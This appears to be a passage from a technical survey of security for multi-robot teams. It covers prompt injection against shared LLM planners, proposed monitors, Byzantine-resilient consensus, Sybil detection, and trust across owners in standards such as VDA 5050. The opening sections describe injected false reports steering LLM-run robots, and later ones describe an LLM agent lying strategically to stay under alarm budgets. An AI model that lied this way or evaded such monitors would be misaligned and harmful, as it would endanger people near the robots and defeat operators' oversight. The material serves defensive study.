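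However, a fixed text is a weak test. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write better attacks against GPT-4o, and these succeeded in a third of cases against the newer GPT-5.4, which had resisted all three standard texts they tried. Their texts also gave instructions, whereas a false report that a corridor is empty contains no instruction for a model to refuse. The set-ups of Liu, Wang and colleagues were more vulnerable to false facts than to injected commands. How a current model would behave with several robots' reports in one prompt is still unknown.

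### Four rules for designers

Nagaraja and colleagues draw four design principles from their results but tested only the first, which is to keep each robot's inputs separate. They did this with separate model calls, which prevent the model from comparing all the robots' observations when it chooses an action. They mention this drawback but do not measure it. For a drone and a ground robot, that comparison may be the main reason to have a shared planner.

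The second principle is to isolate shared state, such as the memory. The researchers did not test this, and they expect it to harm coordination because robots would stop learning about the building from one another. A filter that blocked only false facts would be better, but they call building one an open problem.

Third, nothing else in the prompt should be able to change the operator's task, and a run should end as soon as the task is complete. This has some indirect support, since the clean robot under separate calls kept to its original task when its subtask list conflicted with it. The researchers did not test a protected task field or an early stop.

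The fourth principle is to list the robots in order of trust, with those that handle untrusted input last. It is only as strong as the prompt-order explanation it is based on. Listing the least trusted robot last might protect its teammates, but two studies that did not involve robots suggest it could also make that robot more likely to obey injected text. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed injected text 51.2% of the time when it was at the end of a source and 39.5% when it was at the start, although the order in which an agent read its sources made little difference. *ToolHazard* (2026) likewise found that injected text was more effective in the later fields of a software tool's reply.

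### Three levels of monitoring

The researchers also propose three kinds of monitor, none of which they built.

Action monitoring flags physical actions that the task does not require. It would have caught a robot breaking a mug while putting away groceries. It would be less likely to catch an attack whose steps resemble the real job, such as sending a delivery robot to the wrong shelf.

Delegation monitoring traces which robot's input introduced a harmful idea and which robot the planner then assigned the work to. In the kitchen example, it would identify Alice's observations as well as Bob's actions. This is hard to trace after a shared call, because one reply covers all the robots and may not state which observation led to which action. The planner would have to record where each claim came from.

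Reasoning monitoring checks for signs of trouble in the text that the model writes before it chooses an action. For example, the model may justify Bob's next move by citing a hazard that Bob has never observed. In one run, this sign appeared 20 steps before the harmful act, which would have given an operator time to step in. But the same check would also flag sound reasoning, because robots share information so that they can act on things they have not seen. If a drone correctly warns of a chemical spill, the reasoning for a ground robot's detour will mention a hazard that the ground robot has not observed.

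## How much damage can a lying robot do without being caught?

A robot can limit the harm from a lying teammate without knowing which teammate is lying, as long as several robots measure the same thing. Suppose some drones have to agree on a height at which to carry a shared load. Each drone starts with its own estimate and repeatedly averages it with the numbers sent by its neighbours (the teammates it exchanges messages with directly, wherever they are) until the numbers converge. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) explain in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that with plain averaging, one drone that keeps sending the same number can pull the whole group to that number.

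Such a drone has a Byzantine fault: it departs from the agreed rules, whether through malice or because something in it is broken.

### Dropping the extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues analyse a simple filter named W-MSR, short for weighted mean-subsequence-reduced. The designers choose a number *F*, the largest number of faulty neighbours they expect any robot to have. In each round, a robot does three things:

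- It drops the *F* highest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
- It drops the *F* lowest of the values below its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
- It averages the remaining values with its own.

For example, a robot's own value is 10, its neighbours send 9, 11, 12 and 100, and *F* = 1. Three values are above 10, so the robot drops the highest, 100. Only 9 is below 10, so the robot drops that too. The average of the remaining values, 10, 11 and 12, is 11. Without the filter, the average of all five values would be 28.4. The robot also dropped the 9 from an honest neighbour, because it cannot tell which neighbours are honest.

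A liar can still influence the result by staying within the range of the honest values. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a network of 14 nodes in which one was malicious and the others started with values between 0 and 1. The malicious node could bring the others to any value within that range, but not outside it. If the drones' estimates run from 20 to 30 metres, this is harmless when every height in between is safe but dangerous if a cable hangs at 22 metres.

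The filter also drops a correct value that only one robot has. If the neighbour that sent 100 were the only drone that could see a chimney, the others would ignore the number they needed. W-MSR therefore suits robots that measure the same quantity, but not a drone that reports what the ground robots cannot see.

### Which links the filter needs

Suppose a team has four drones and four ground robots. Each robot exchanges messages with the three others of its own kind and with two of the other kind. The drones start with the value 10, the ground robots start with 20, and *F* is 2. Each drone receives 20 from two ground robots and drops both values as extreme. Each ground robot likewise drops the two 10s it receives, so the values never change, even though no robot is lying.

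LeBlanc and colleagues use a network of this shape to show that the filter can fail even when the robots are well connected. An attacker would have to disable five of the eight robots to cut any of the remaining ones off from the others, yet the filter still fails because the network lacks a property they call robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two groups of robots with no members in common, at least one group contains a robot with at least *r* neighbours outside its group. If the two groups are the drones and the ground robots, no robot in the example has more than two neighbours outside its group, so the network is not 3-robust.

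If each honest robot has at most *F* faulty neighbours, W-MSR brings the honest robots to agreement on any network that is (2*F* + 1)-robust. To see why, suppose one group of robots holds the highest values and another the lowest. Some robot in one of these groups has at least 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group. Up to *F* of them may be lying, and the robot drops up to *F* values, so at least one honest value from outside remains to move the robot's own value towards the others.

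A small team may be unable to meet this condition. According to *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025), a network of *n* robots is most robust when every robot hears every other, and its robustness is then *n*/2, rounded up. A team therefore needs at least five robots to be 3-robust, the level that covers one liar, and at least nine to reach the level that covers two. LeBlanc and colleagues' exact conditions are less demanding when every robot hears every other. Under those conditions, a team of three can withstand one liar that has to send everyone the same number, and a team of four can withstand one that can send different numbers to different robots.

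Robustness is hard to check in a large network. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012) proved in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* that deciding whether a network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete for any *r* of 2 or more, so no polynomial-time method is known. Checking every pair of groups takes 28,501 comparisons for ten robots and about 100 trillion for thirty.

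Designers can avoid the problem by starting with an *r*-robust network and adding robots that each listen to at least *r* existing members, which keeps the larger network *r*-robust. Links may also come and go as robots move. In one of LeBlanc and colleagues' simulations, about half of the links disappeared in nine of every ten rounds, which slowed agreement but did not prevent it.

### One robot under many names

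W-MSR relies on a count of faulty neighbours, so an attacker who can invent neighbours defeats it. If the sender of 100 in the earlier example used three names, the robot would receive 9, 11, 12, 100, 100 and 100. It would drop the 9 and one of the 100s, and the average would be 46.6. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Certificates from a common authority can prevent it, but not every team has such an authority.

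Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Guaranteeing Spoof-Resilient Multi-Robot Networks*, use the radio signal to look for invented robots. A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver directly and also after bouncing off walls and objects. A drone with two small antennas turns on the spot and calculates how much power arrives from each direction. This pattern is a fingerprint that depends on where the transmitter is, so if one robot sends messages under six names, all six have nearly the same fingerprint.

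For each name *i*, the drone calculates a confidence value,

*αᵢ* = *βᵢ* × ∏(1 − *γᵢⱼ*).

Here *βᵢ* is close to 1 if the signal comes from the direction of *i*'s reported position. The value *γᵢⱼ* is close to 1 if *i* and another name *j* have matching fingerprints, and the product runs over all the other names. A name with *β* = 0.95 whose fingerprint matches that of one other name with *γ* = 0.9 scores only 0.095. The drone treats names that score below 0.5 as fake.

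The researchers tested this indoors with two drones and ten small ground robots. They compared it with a simpler method that uses only signal strength.

| Attacker | Fakes detected, fingerprints | Genuine robots flagged, fingerprints | Fakes detected, signal strength | Genuine robots flagged, signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
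| Varying its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

Varying the transmit power does not defeat the fingerprint method because the drone uses the ratio of the signal strengths at its two antennas, and a stronger signal raises both by the same factor.

Without the confidence values, the fakes would have changed where the drones flew. In one task, two drones had to hover close to the ground robots they served, and an attacker invented extra robots to draw them away. Unprotected drones ended up an average of 3.77 metres from their best positions, compared with 0.02 metres for protected ones. In a delivery task, a drone that visited every claimed customer flew 41.78 metres on average. The protected drone flew 12.05 metres, close to the 10.91 metres needed to visit only the genuine customers.

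Gil and colleagues assume that each attacker has a single Wi-Fi antenna and that the drones providing the service are honest. Their method also works better where walls reflect the signals. In a chamber that absorbed reflections, a genuine robot directly in line with the attacker looked fake, although a separation of about three degrees was enough to tell them apart. Drones in open air may get similarly few reflections. *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust* (2020) points out that radio noise also limits such methods to probabilistic guarantees.

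Repeated observations can reduce the uncertainty. If each one classifies a neighbour correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 observations is right 98.8% of the time. In *Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021), robots spend an initial period only collecting trust observations, then average values from the neighbours they have come to trust. The attackers' effect on the result shrinks exponentially as this period gets longer. Under certain conditions, honest robots can agree even when malicious ones exceed half of the network's connectivity, which is beyond the classical limit for methods that use only the transmitted data.

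A robot that misbehaves only occasionally is harder to identify because its good behaviour raises its average trust score. In *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions*, Aydın, Akgün and colleagues (2024) found that a constant trust threshold fails in this case and proposed one that changes over time.

### When the neighbours are language models

W-MSR assumes that honest robots do the arithmetic exactly as programmed, but language models may not. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 LLM agents to settle on one number, and no agent had a reason to prefer any particular number. Larger groups agreed less often even when every agent was honest, and a single Byzantine agent made agreement collapse. Honest groups also agreed less often when their instructions warned them about possible Byzantine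 agents.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) likewise found that LLM agents failed to reach agreement in networks where theory guarantees that a method for doing so exists. Adding classical filters improved agreement, but how much depended on how robust the network already was.

Earlier results were more encouraging. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reported that a group of seven LLM agents still performed well when six were malicious, while traditional agents tolerated two or three at most. The paper also proposes a method in which each agent states its confidence and the group favours confident answers. A lying agent could exploit this by claiming to be certain.

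Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested that weakness on questions with known answers. They also designed an alternative in which each agent scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. The agent then drops up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers among those it rates below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. Because the agent drops answers only from the bottom of the ranking, an (*F* + 1)-robust network is enough to keep the group connected after filtering.

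In one test on competition mathematics, four honest agents using GPT-5.6-sol answered every question correctly before any communication. Three adversaries then sent wrong answers with a stated confidence of 1. The honest agents' accuracy fell to 10% when the group relied on stated confidence, but only to 93% when each agent did its own scoring. A test on another set of competition problems had just one adversary, with two weaker honest agents and four stronger ones, all connected to one another. The stronger agents' accuracy fell from 78% to zero under stated confidence and from 74% to 67% under their own scoring.

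The protection takes time because seven agents need 91 model calls to answer one question over six rounds, or 13 calls for each agent in sequence. An overconfident agent may also give correct answers low scores and keep its own mistake. Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and one type of adversary.

Applying this to robots raises a more basic problem. A language model can check a mathematical answer by working through the math, but it cannot tell from a message whether a distant corridor is empty, so a robot has to go and look.

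### A survey in which checking costs something

*Lie Rarely, Lie Big*, a later paper by Anand and Pappas, studies robots that can check each other's reports by taking their own measurements, but can take only a limited number. The robots survey a grid of cells, each with a fixed but unknown value, such as a radiation level. In the main set-up, four robots share a grid of 36 cells and each can take 14 measurements. Covering the grid takes nine measurements per robot, which leaves each robot five for checking teammates' readings. Values run from 0 to 100, and sensor noise has a standard deviation of 4.

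A cell with one reading is provisional but still counts in the final map. If a second robot measures the cell and the two readings agree, the map uses their average. If they disagree, the map leaves the cell out. A lie therefore does the most harm in a cell that no other robot measures.

Each robot runs two alarms on its neighbours' readings. One goes off if two readings of the same cell differ by more than about 11. Sensor noise makes 5% of honest pairs differ by that much too. The other alarm catches smaller lies by keeping a running total for each neighbour. After each comparison, the robot adds the size of the difference, subtracts 6.8 and resets the total to zero if it is negative. The alarm goes off when the total passes 6.4. Honest readings differ by about 4.5 on average, so the total usually stays low. Two differences of 10.5 in a row would take it from zero to 3.7 and then 7.4, which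 sets off the alarm although neither difference would alone.

Honest robots also cause some alarms, so the researchers call an attack stealthy with a budget of *ε* if, on average, it causes at most *ε* more alarms of each kind during the mission than an honest robot would.

### How likely is another robot to check?

The liar's risk depends on *q*, the probability that one of its neighbours measures a cell again after the liar has reported it. The researchers assume that a robot picks a reading to check at random from its pool, the provisional readings by its neighbours. If neighbour *j* makes at least *sⱼ* checks while the reading is in its pool, and the pool never holds more than *Eⱼ* readings, then

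*q* ≥ 1 − ∏(1 − 1/*Eⱼ*)^*sⱼ*,

where the product runs over all the liar's neighbours.

Suppose the liar has two neighbours, and each makes five checks from a pool of ten readings. One check misses a particular reading with probability 0.9, and all ten checks miss it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. The probability that some check finds it is therefore at least 0.65.

A lying robot with more neighbours faces more checks, but neighbours with many other teammates to check will check it less. False reports sent late are also less likely to be caught, because fewer checks remain.

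### How much damage one alarm buys

The researchers measure damage as the extra error in the liar's cells, added up over the map. For cells that the liar reports first, the limit is approximately

damage ≤ *εV*(1 − *q*) / ((1 − *β*)*q*),

where *V* is the range of possible values, *β* is the false-alarm rate and *q* is the lowest chance of a check on any of the liar's first reports. With *V* = 100, *ε* = 1, *β* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.65 from the example above, the limit is about 56 units.

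A lie of 100 units has a 65% chance of being checked by a second measurement, which almost always sets off an alarm. An honest reading checked the same way would set one off 5% of the time anyway, so each lie adds about 0.62 alarms. A robot limited to one extra alarm can therefore tell about 1.6 such lies. Each has a 35% chance of staying in the map at full size, so the limit on the total expected error is about 1.6 × 35, or 56 units. If *q*, the chance of a second measurement, were only 0.35, the limit would be about 195 units.

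A liar would choose such large lies because a moderate lie carries almost the same risk and does much less damage. The table gives the damage per extra alarm, calculated from the paper's full formula with the settings above.

| Size of the lie | *q* = 0.65 | *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 24 | 11 |
| 20 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 55 | 5.4 |

A second measurement catches a lie of 20 about 94% of the time, so a lie that size is nearly as risky as a lie of 100. At *q* = 0.65, the liar does best by telling a few very large lies and otherwise reporting honestly. At *q* = 0.95, very few large lies would go undetected, so small lies hidden in the sensor noise work better. With these settings, the best strategy changes at a *q* of about 0.89. This threshold accounts only for the alarm for single differences, not for the running total, which is meant to catch repeated small lies.

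When the liar measures a cell after an honest robot, it can report a value just close enough to the honest one to avoid both alarms. With these settings, it can shift its own reading by about 6.8 units and the average by half that. The researchers' limit for each such cell is 6.6 units of extra error, on top of the 56.

### Why the team must save some checks for the end

Every reading in the shared map is labelled with the robot that took it, so a liar can count how many measurements each neighbour has left. Once the neighbours have none, *q* is zero and the liar can report anything without risk. The 56-unit limit then no longer applies, because it holds only when every report has some chance of being checked.

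The researchers propose a deadline after which the team accepts no new readings except checks. Each neighbour *j* saves *Rⱼ* checks for after the deadline. If its pool then holds at most *Eⱼ* readings, and no robot outside the liar's neighbours checks them first, every reading the liar reports first has

*q* ≥ 1 − exp(−Σ*Rⱼ*/*Eⱼ*).

If two neighbours each save five checks for pools of ten, the sum is 1 and *q* is at least 0.63. No such guarantee is possible if they save too few. If the liar can still report ten cells after its neighbours have used everything except their saved checks, the neighbours need at least seven of those checks between them to give all ten cells a *q* of 0.65. Saving checks also reduces the number of new cells the team can survey. The experiments did not include the deadline, so its effect on a real mission is untested.

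### Scripted robots and robots run by a language model

The researchers compared two honest teams in simulation. The scripted team followed the assumptions exactly, with five random checks per robot. The robots in the other team used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and were told that a teammate might be compromised but not how much to check.

With no liar present, neighbours checked 35% of the relevant readings in the scripted team, against a calculated minimum of 19%. In the LLM team they checked 72%, against a minimum of 41%. The LLM robots chose which readings to check roughly at random, as the theory assumes.

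The researchers then added a scripted liar that used the strategy from the theory. Each damage figure is an average over ten missions. The limits for the LLM team are based on the number of extra alarms the liar actually caused, which was more than its budget.

| Alarm budget | Damage, scripted team | Limit, scripted team | Damage, LLM team | Limit, LLM team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 63 | 84 | 20 | 31 |
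| 0.5 | 86 | 122 | 59 | 55 |
| 1 | 118 | 216 | 65 | 118 |
| 2 | 278 | 582 | 99 | 279 |

Damage exceeded the limit in one case, 59 against 55, but the difference is well within the statistical error of 16. The researchers also calculated the limits from the average *q*, which gives a lower limit than the smallest *q* used in the theory.

The liar exceeded its budget against the LLM team because two neighbours sometimes checked the same lie and each raised an alarm. This happened with 12% of its lies. Duplicate checks use up measurements, but they make it harder for a liar to predict how many alarms it will cause.

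In a third experiment, a language model played the liar. Its instructions explained the alarms, set a budget and reported how many alarms it had caused so far. The model told about 12 lies per mission, nearly all at 0 or 100, and caused 10 to 12 extra alarms of the first kind whether its budget was 0.25 or 2. Its average damage ranged from 48 to 118 units, with no clear link to the budget. The scripted liar did 59 to 65 units of damage to the same team while causing at most 1.4 extra alarms.

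A team that counted alarms would have noticed the lying LLM during the mission. But the experiment is weak evidence about more capable models, which might limit how many alarms they trigger.

The honest LLM robots had a different weakness, which was inconsistent checking. Under the same instructions, they made from 1 to 13 checks per mission, with an average of 8.2. A robot that spent 13 of its 14 measurements on checks could have surveyed at most one new cell. The amount of checking determines *q*, so designers who need a particular level of protection would have to enforce it with a rule such as the deadline, rather than rely on the model's judgement.

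The LLM robots also did not use the reported values to decide which readings to check. They checked 68% of the scripted liar's large lies and 62% of its honest readings, a difference that could be chance. This was partly because the task gave every cell an independent random value, so a reading of 100 next to one of 50 was not suspicious. In a real survey, neighbouring cells often have similar values, so a robot could check readings that differ sharply from those nearby. The theory excludes such a rule, so a team that used one might do better than the theoretical limits.

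### One liar, fixed values and one message for everyone

The limits assume exactly one liar, so they do not cover two that confirm each other's readings.

They also assume that values do not change during the mission. A radiation level may stay the same for an hour, but a person can leave a corridor after one robot checks it and before another does. The two robots would then disagree although both were honest, and the alarm would count against the one that reported first. Allowing larger differences between reports would reduce these false alarms but also let larger lies go undetected.

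The third assumption is that the liar sends the same map to all its neighbours. This is reasonable for a signed radio broadcast that every neighbour receives. If robots use separate connections, a liar could report 20 to one neighbour and 80 to another, and the theory does not cover that case.

A lying robot can also damage the map by leaving holes in it instead of errors. The map leaves out any cell on which two robots disagree, so a lying robot can remove a correct reading by contradicting it. This sets off alarms, but the damage limit covers only errors in the cells that remain, not the holes.

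Finally, the limit applies only to the total error, not to its location. In the example, 56 units is an average over many missions, but a single lie of 100 that escapes a check stays in the map at full size. If the affected cell is on a ground robot's route, that one lie may be enough to achieve the attacker's goal.

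## How can robots from different makers or owners decide whom to trust?

A robot can prove its identity to another owner's robot with a certificate, as long as both owners accept the authority that issued it. The robot needs a separate signed permission to show which orders it may give. Neither document shows that the robot's reports are true.

A team with one owner can often treat identity and permission as the same thing, because the owner gives keys only to robots on the team. In a mixed team, each owner may have its own certificate authority, and there may be no one with the right to command every robot. The robots may also need a gateway, a program that translates between their message formats.

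Even a correct translation can change what a message means. In one system, "priority" may mean that a delivery is late, while in another it may mean that other vehicles must give way. A report that an area is "cleared" may mean that the robot saw no people there, that it has finished its work there, or that a supervisor has given permission to enter.

*Challenges for Secure and Trustworthy UAS Collaboration*, from the EU cybersecurity project CONCORDIA, explains that drones that don't know each other must detect each other, set up a secure channel, and then decide which joint actions are safe. The project considers this decision particularly critical, and a secure channel alone is not enough to make it.

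### What the standards leave to the integrator

VDA 5050 is a standard for messages between mobile robots in factories or warehouses and the fleet control, the central program that directs them. Two German industry associations, VDA and VDMA, developed it so that robots from different makers can work in the same space. The current version, 3.0, is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). According to VDA's release announcement (2026), it is the first version to take account of key features of robots that plan their own paths.

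Cybus' *VDA 5050 AGV Integration* explains that robots and fleet control communicate only through a broker, a server that forwards messages on named channels. An order might travel on the channel "vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/order", whose name includes the robot's maker (KIT) and serial number (0001). The name identifies the robot that should receive the order, but it does not prove who sent the order.

The standard excludes cybersecurity and leaves protocol security to the broker's configuration. The integrator, the company that connects the robots to the fleet control, therefore has to decide who may log in and who may publish orders. If the broker let every connected robot publish on every channel, one compromised robot could command the others, much as one Shark vacuum's certificate worked on other people's vacuums.

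Even if the connections were encrypted, the broker could still read and change messages. The OPC Foundation, which publishes another industrial standard that can use the same kind of broker, notes that this arrangement requires trusting the broker.

VDA 5050 also leaves out traffic priorities and the division of responsibilities among operators, integrators and makers. The fleet control may have a rule that bars a robot from a certain path, but it does not send such restrictions to the robot. The robot therefore cannot check its route against the site's rules and has to treat every path in its order as permitted. Remote control by a person is not part of the standard, and integrators typically add it separately for each type of robot, according to Wagner, Toenning and colleagues in *Teleoperating Mobile Robots via VDA 5050*. Each of these additions is another command channel that must be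 secured.

STANAG 4586 is a NATO agreement that lets allies use one another's drones and ground control stations. Defense Update's *STANAG 4586* describes the agreement's five levels of interoperability. At level 1, a unit receives a drone's data indirectly, and at level 2, directly from the drone. Level 3 adds control of the payload, such as a camera. Level 4 adds control of the flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery.

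The levels give allies a common way to describe how much control a station has over a drone. For example, one army could let another point a drone's camera without letting it fly the drone. But the levels don't establish which station should have control or whether a station asking for it is genuine. According to NATO's *Standard Interfaces of Unmanned Aircraft (UA) Control System (UCS)* (2017), compliance alone "enables, but does not achieve" full interoperability. Levels 3 to 5 rely on the allies having a separate operational plan for letting another unit control the drone or its payload. An integrator also has to find out which edition each ally's equipment follows, because a standards catalogue lists NATO's 2017 companion volume on message formats as superseded in 2021.

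Open-RMF is open-source software that coordinates robot fleets from different makers and the doors and lifts they share. It runs on ROS 2, and each fleet connects through an adapter that translates its messages. An integrator has to turn on ROS 2's security features to authenticate these messages. Even then, the adapter's certificate would not identify the robot that sent a message, as with the translator between ROS 2 and MAVLink.

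### How a gateway can turn a report into an order

Gateways of this kind already exist. TUM's *Connector software* describes an open-source program, developed with the company idealworks, that connects robots running ROS to VDA 5050. The program supported version 1.1 of the standard at its release. New major versions of VDA 5050 usually contain changes that older software cannot handle.

Suppose a contractor's drone inspects a factory roof while VDA 5050 carriers work below. The drone finishes photographing bay 4 and reports "bay 4 clear". The contractor uses "clear" to mean that the inspection is finished, but the gateway's programmer took it to mean that nobody was in the bay.

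| Step | Message | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Drone to gateway | "Bay 4 clear", with no signature | That the format is correct |
| Gateway to fleet control | Bay 4 is open to traffic | The gateway's certificate |
| Fleet control to carrier | Drive through bay 4 | That the order came through the usual broker |

The carrier receives a genuine order from its own fleet control, even if people are working in bay 4. VDA 5050 would not prevent this because it does not cover links between the fleet control and outside systems such as the gateway. An attacker who could send unsigned text to the gateway could get the same result without breaking into the carrier, the fleet control or the broker.

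A signature on the drone's message would stop that attacker but not correct the misunderstanding. A safer gateway would forward the drone's identity, the time and the original wording, and label the message as a report. The fleet control could then wait for permission from someone entitled to open the bay. This would cause a delay whenever the bay really was empty.

### Four designs for identity, authority and truth

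Researchers have proposed several designs for teams with more than one owner or operator. *Instant Friend-or-Foe Identification for Stealth Devices in Coalition-Drone Swarms* (Lassfolk and Kari) describes a way for drones from allied countries to recognise one another. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a system that controls who may command air and ground vehicles. *A Blockchain-Based Trust Framework for Resilient Cross-Domain UAV Service Orchestration* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to pass tasks between drones with different owners. The system in *SHIELD* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) changes how much drones trust one another according to their behaviour.

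| Design | Is this robot who it says it is? | May it give this order? | Is what it says true? | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lassfolk and Kari | Certificates from several authorities | Certificate lists the robot's properties | Not covered | None, pseudocode only |
| Rebolo and colleagues | Certificates from one authority | Commander signs a permission for each link | Not covered | Four computers, Wi-Fi and army radios |
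| Wu and colleagues | Registration in a shared ledger | Signed credentials for the mission and each handover | Not covered | Speed compared with two alternatives |
| Wasif and colleagues | Not the focus | Quarantine for unreliable drones | Judged indirectly, from behaviour | Simulated swarms of 8 to 32 drones |

### Recognising an ally without transmitting

Lassfolk and Kari also propose a two-layer trust model, based on certificates, for admitting drones to a coalition swarm. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a conceptual framework. The model governs whether a drone may join the swarm and exchange information, but not which physical actions may follow.

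The friend-or-foe paper shows how the certificates would work in the field. Before a mission, staff at a depot load each drone with a private key, a certificate, and a list of the authorities it should trust. These can include authorities from several allied countries. Each radio message then includes the sender's certificate, a timestamp, a sequence number and a signature. The receiver makes four checks and leaves the most demanding calculation until last:

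1. The authority that issued the certificate is on the receiver's list.
2. The timestamp is recent enough.
3. The certificate is genuine and has not expired.
4. The signature on the message matches the key in the certificate.

A valuable drone can identify allies without revealing its own position by listening to two other drones exchange ordinary messages and checking the certificate of one of them. It asks that drone to relay its messages only after this check. In a normal authentication exchange, it would have to transmit before it knew whether the other drone was an ally.

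The certificates make every message longer. Lassfolk and Kari cite earlier estimates of 13% to 27% extra for messages with 500 to 1,000 bytes of data. That is about 130 bytes at either end of the range, which would more than triple the size of a 50-byte position report. A receiver can save computing time by remembering certificates it has already checked, but this does not shorten the messages.

The silent drone is also vulnerable at a first meeting, when it has no earlier sequence number to compare and only the timestamp protects it from a repeated message. An attacker who quickly rebroadcast a genuine message could make a distant ally seem close. The drone might then transmit and reveal its position.

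The certificate may state that a drone can act as a relay. This helps another drone choose a partner, but it does not give the relay authority to redirect that drone. The paper contains no tests with radios or drones.

### A separate permission for each link

Rebolo and colleagues designed the NC2S system for the Portuguese Army, which wants to use commercial drones and ground vehicles. An offline certificate authority identifies every control station and vehicle, and a tactical commander separately signs credentials that state what each may do.

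A credential covers one direction of one link. It contains the keys of both ends, the permitted operations, and a start and end time. The policy builds on STANAG 4586's levels of interoperability. For example, station A might have a credential to watch a vehicle's position while station B has one to drive it. If A sends a steering command, the vehicle should reject it even though A's certificate is valid.

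Small programs at both ends wrap ordinary MAVLink packets in the secure format, so the army does not have to change the drone's autopilot or the control station's software.

The commander can transfer control from one station to another in two ways. To end the first station's access, the commander cancels its credential and lets the second station connect. If both stations are already connected, the commander sends new credentials that give control to the second and limit the first to monitoring.

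| Step | All links on Wi-Fi | Commander's link on army radio |
|---|---|---|
| Commander connects to a control station | 0.30 s | 16.1 s |
| Transfer by cancelling the old credential | 0.27–0.30 s | 1.20–1.82 s |
| Transfer by changing both credentials | 0.05–0.09 s | 0.97–1.84 s |

Rebolo and colleagues calculated the transfer times from the average duration of each step over seven runs. They left out the time the commander needs to decide and press the buttons. The vehicle's own link stayed on Wi-Fi because its position and status data needed about 32 kilobits per second, and the army radio carried only about 5.

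When the commander changes both credentials, the two updates may arrive at different times. Both stations can briefly steer the vehicle if the second station's update arrives first, and neither can if the first station's does. Over the radio, this gap could last a large fraction of a second. A slow ground vehicle can stop and wait, but a drone near an obstacle needs a rule for what to do in the meantime.

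NC2S also discards messages whose timestamps fall outside a 400-millisecond window, to prevent replay. This leaves little margin on the army radio, where a one-way message took about that long. Even so, average losses in the radio test stayed below 1.3%.

These tests used a tablet computer in place of the vehicle and measured speed and reliability. The researchers assessed resistance to attack only by reasoning through known attacks. They list trials with real vehicles as future work.

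A coalition might find the central authority hard to accept because the authority creates the private key of every station and vehicle. Whoever runs it could keep copies and impersonate an ally's drone. Letting each country create its own keys would avoid this risk, but the countries would then have to recognise one another's authorities.

The design also assumes that both stations answer to the same commander, which may not be true when a drone changes owner. In *Civilian-military asset handover*, Ödling, Listou and colleagues (2026) describe a rural drone transport system that an army could also use near the front line. They ask how a civilian operator can securely hand over control of a drone and later get it back, a problem their subtitle calls an unsolved challenge. For the return, the drone would have to accept an order ending the army's authority, and a forged version would be very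 useful to an enemy.

### Passing a task between owners

Wu and colleagues deal with missions that pass from one owner's drones to another's. For example, a fire service's drone might film a forest, a power company's drone might compress the video, and a third owner's drone might relay it. Each owner's drones form a domain, and a nearby computer called an edge server registers them. The domains' servers share a blockchain, a record that each server stores and none can secretly change on its own.

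The process has four stages:

1. **Checking before the mission.** A coordinating server looks up all the planned drones in the shared record. If one is missing or lacks authorisation, the check fails for all of them. Otherwise, the server signs a mission credential with an expiry time and sends it to the first drone.
2. **Starting the task.** The first drone checks the signature and expiry time, decrypts the planned route of the task from drone to drone, and does its part.
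3. **Handing over.** The drone prepares a handover credential with the task, the next drone's identity and the time. The server of its own domain signs it. The next drone checks these details, does its part and prepares another handover.
4. **Keeping a record.** After the mission, the domains add the handovers to the blockchain so that investigators can trace who did what.

The tasks in the paper are mostly data processing and relaying, so unlike in NC2S, a handover does not transfer flight control. The handover also requires a connection to the edge server, because the drone cannot sign for its domain by itself.

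The researchers compared their method with a fixed coordinator and with a central authority that checks each drone in turn. Their method had the lowest authentication delay as the chain of drones grew longer, and it completed the most authentications as the number of drones increased. They show these results in graphs but do not state the size of the improvement in the text or describe the drones, network or computers that produced them. They report no attacks on the system.

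The comparison also does not show whether the blockchain itself was useful. Wu and colleagues attribute the shorter delay to checking all the drones at once and then using local handover credentials. Owners could do both with ordinary certificates and an agreed list of drones, but the researchers did not test this.

To choose the coordinator, each candidate server calculates its own score from its position in the network and the share of the mission's drones that it manages. A server becomes the coordinator if it receives no higher score within a set time. The paper describes no check on these scores, so a compromised server could claim the highest one and then sign credentials for drones that should have failed the first stage.

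A shared record needs several honest parties to run it. Its servers use Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, an agreement method that needs at least 3*f* + 1 servers to tolerate *f* faulty ones. Four owners with one server each can therefore tolerate one faulty server, while three owners cannot tolerate any.

The record also grows with every mission and uses energy, and its timestamps could reveal which organisations work together. To limit these problems, Wu and colleagues suggest changing the drones' pseudonyms and storing the full logs elsewhere, keeping only a hash of each log in the blockchain.

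Delay is a further problem if drones have to wait for the servers to agree. *TRIBES* (2026) reports a worst-case agreement delay about a third shorter than that of other decentralised methods in simulation. *Toward Blockchain-Assisted Zero-Trust Secure Communication* (2026) proposes keeping real-time messages separate from the shared ledger. This seems better for collision warnings, but the drones may then act on slightly outdated membership information.

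### Trust that changes with behaviour

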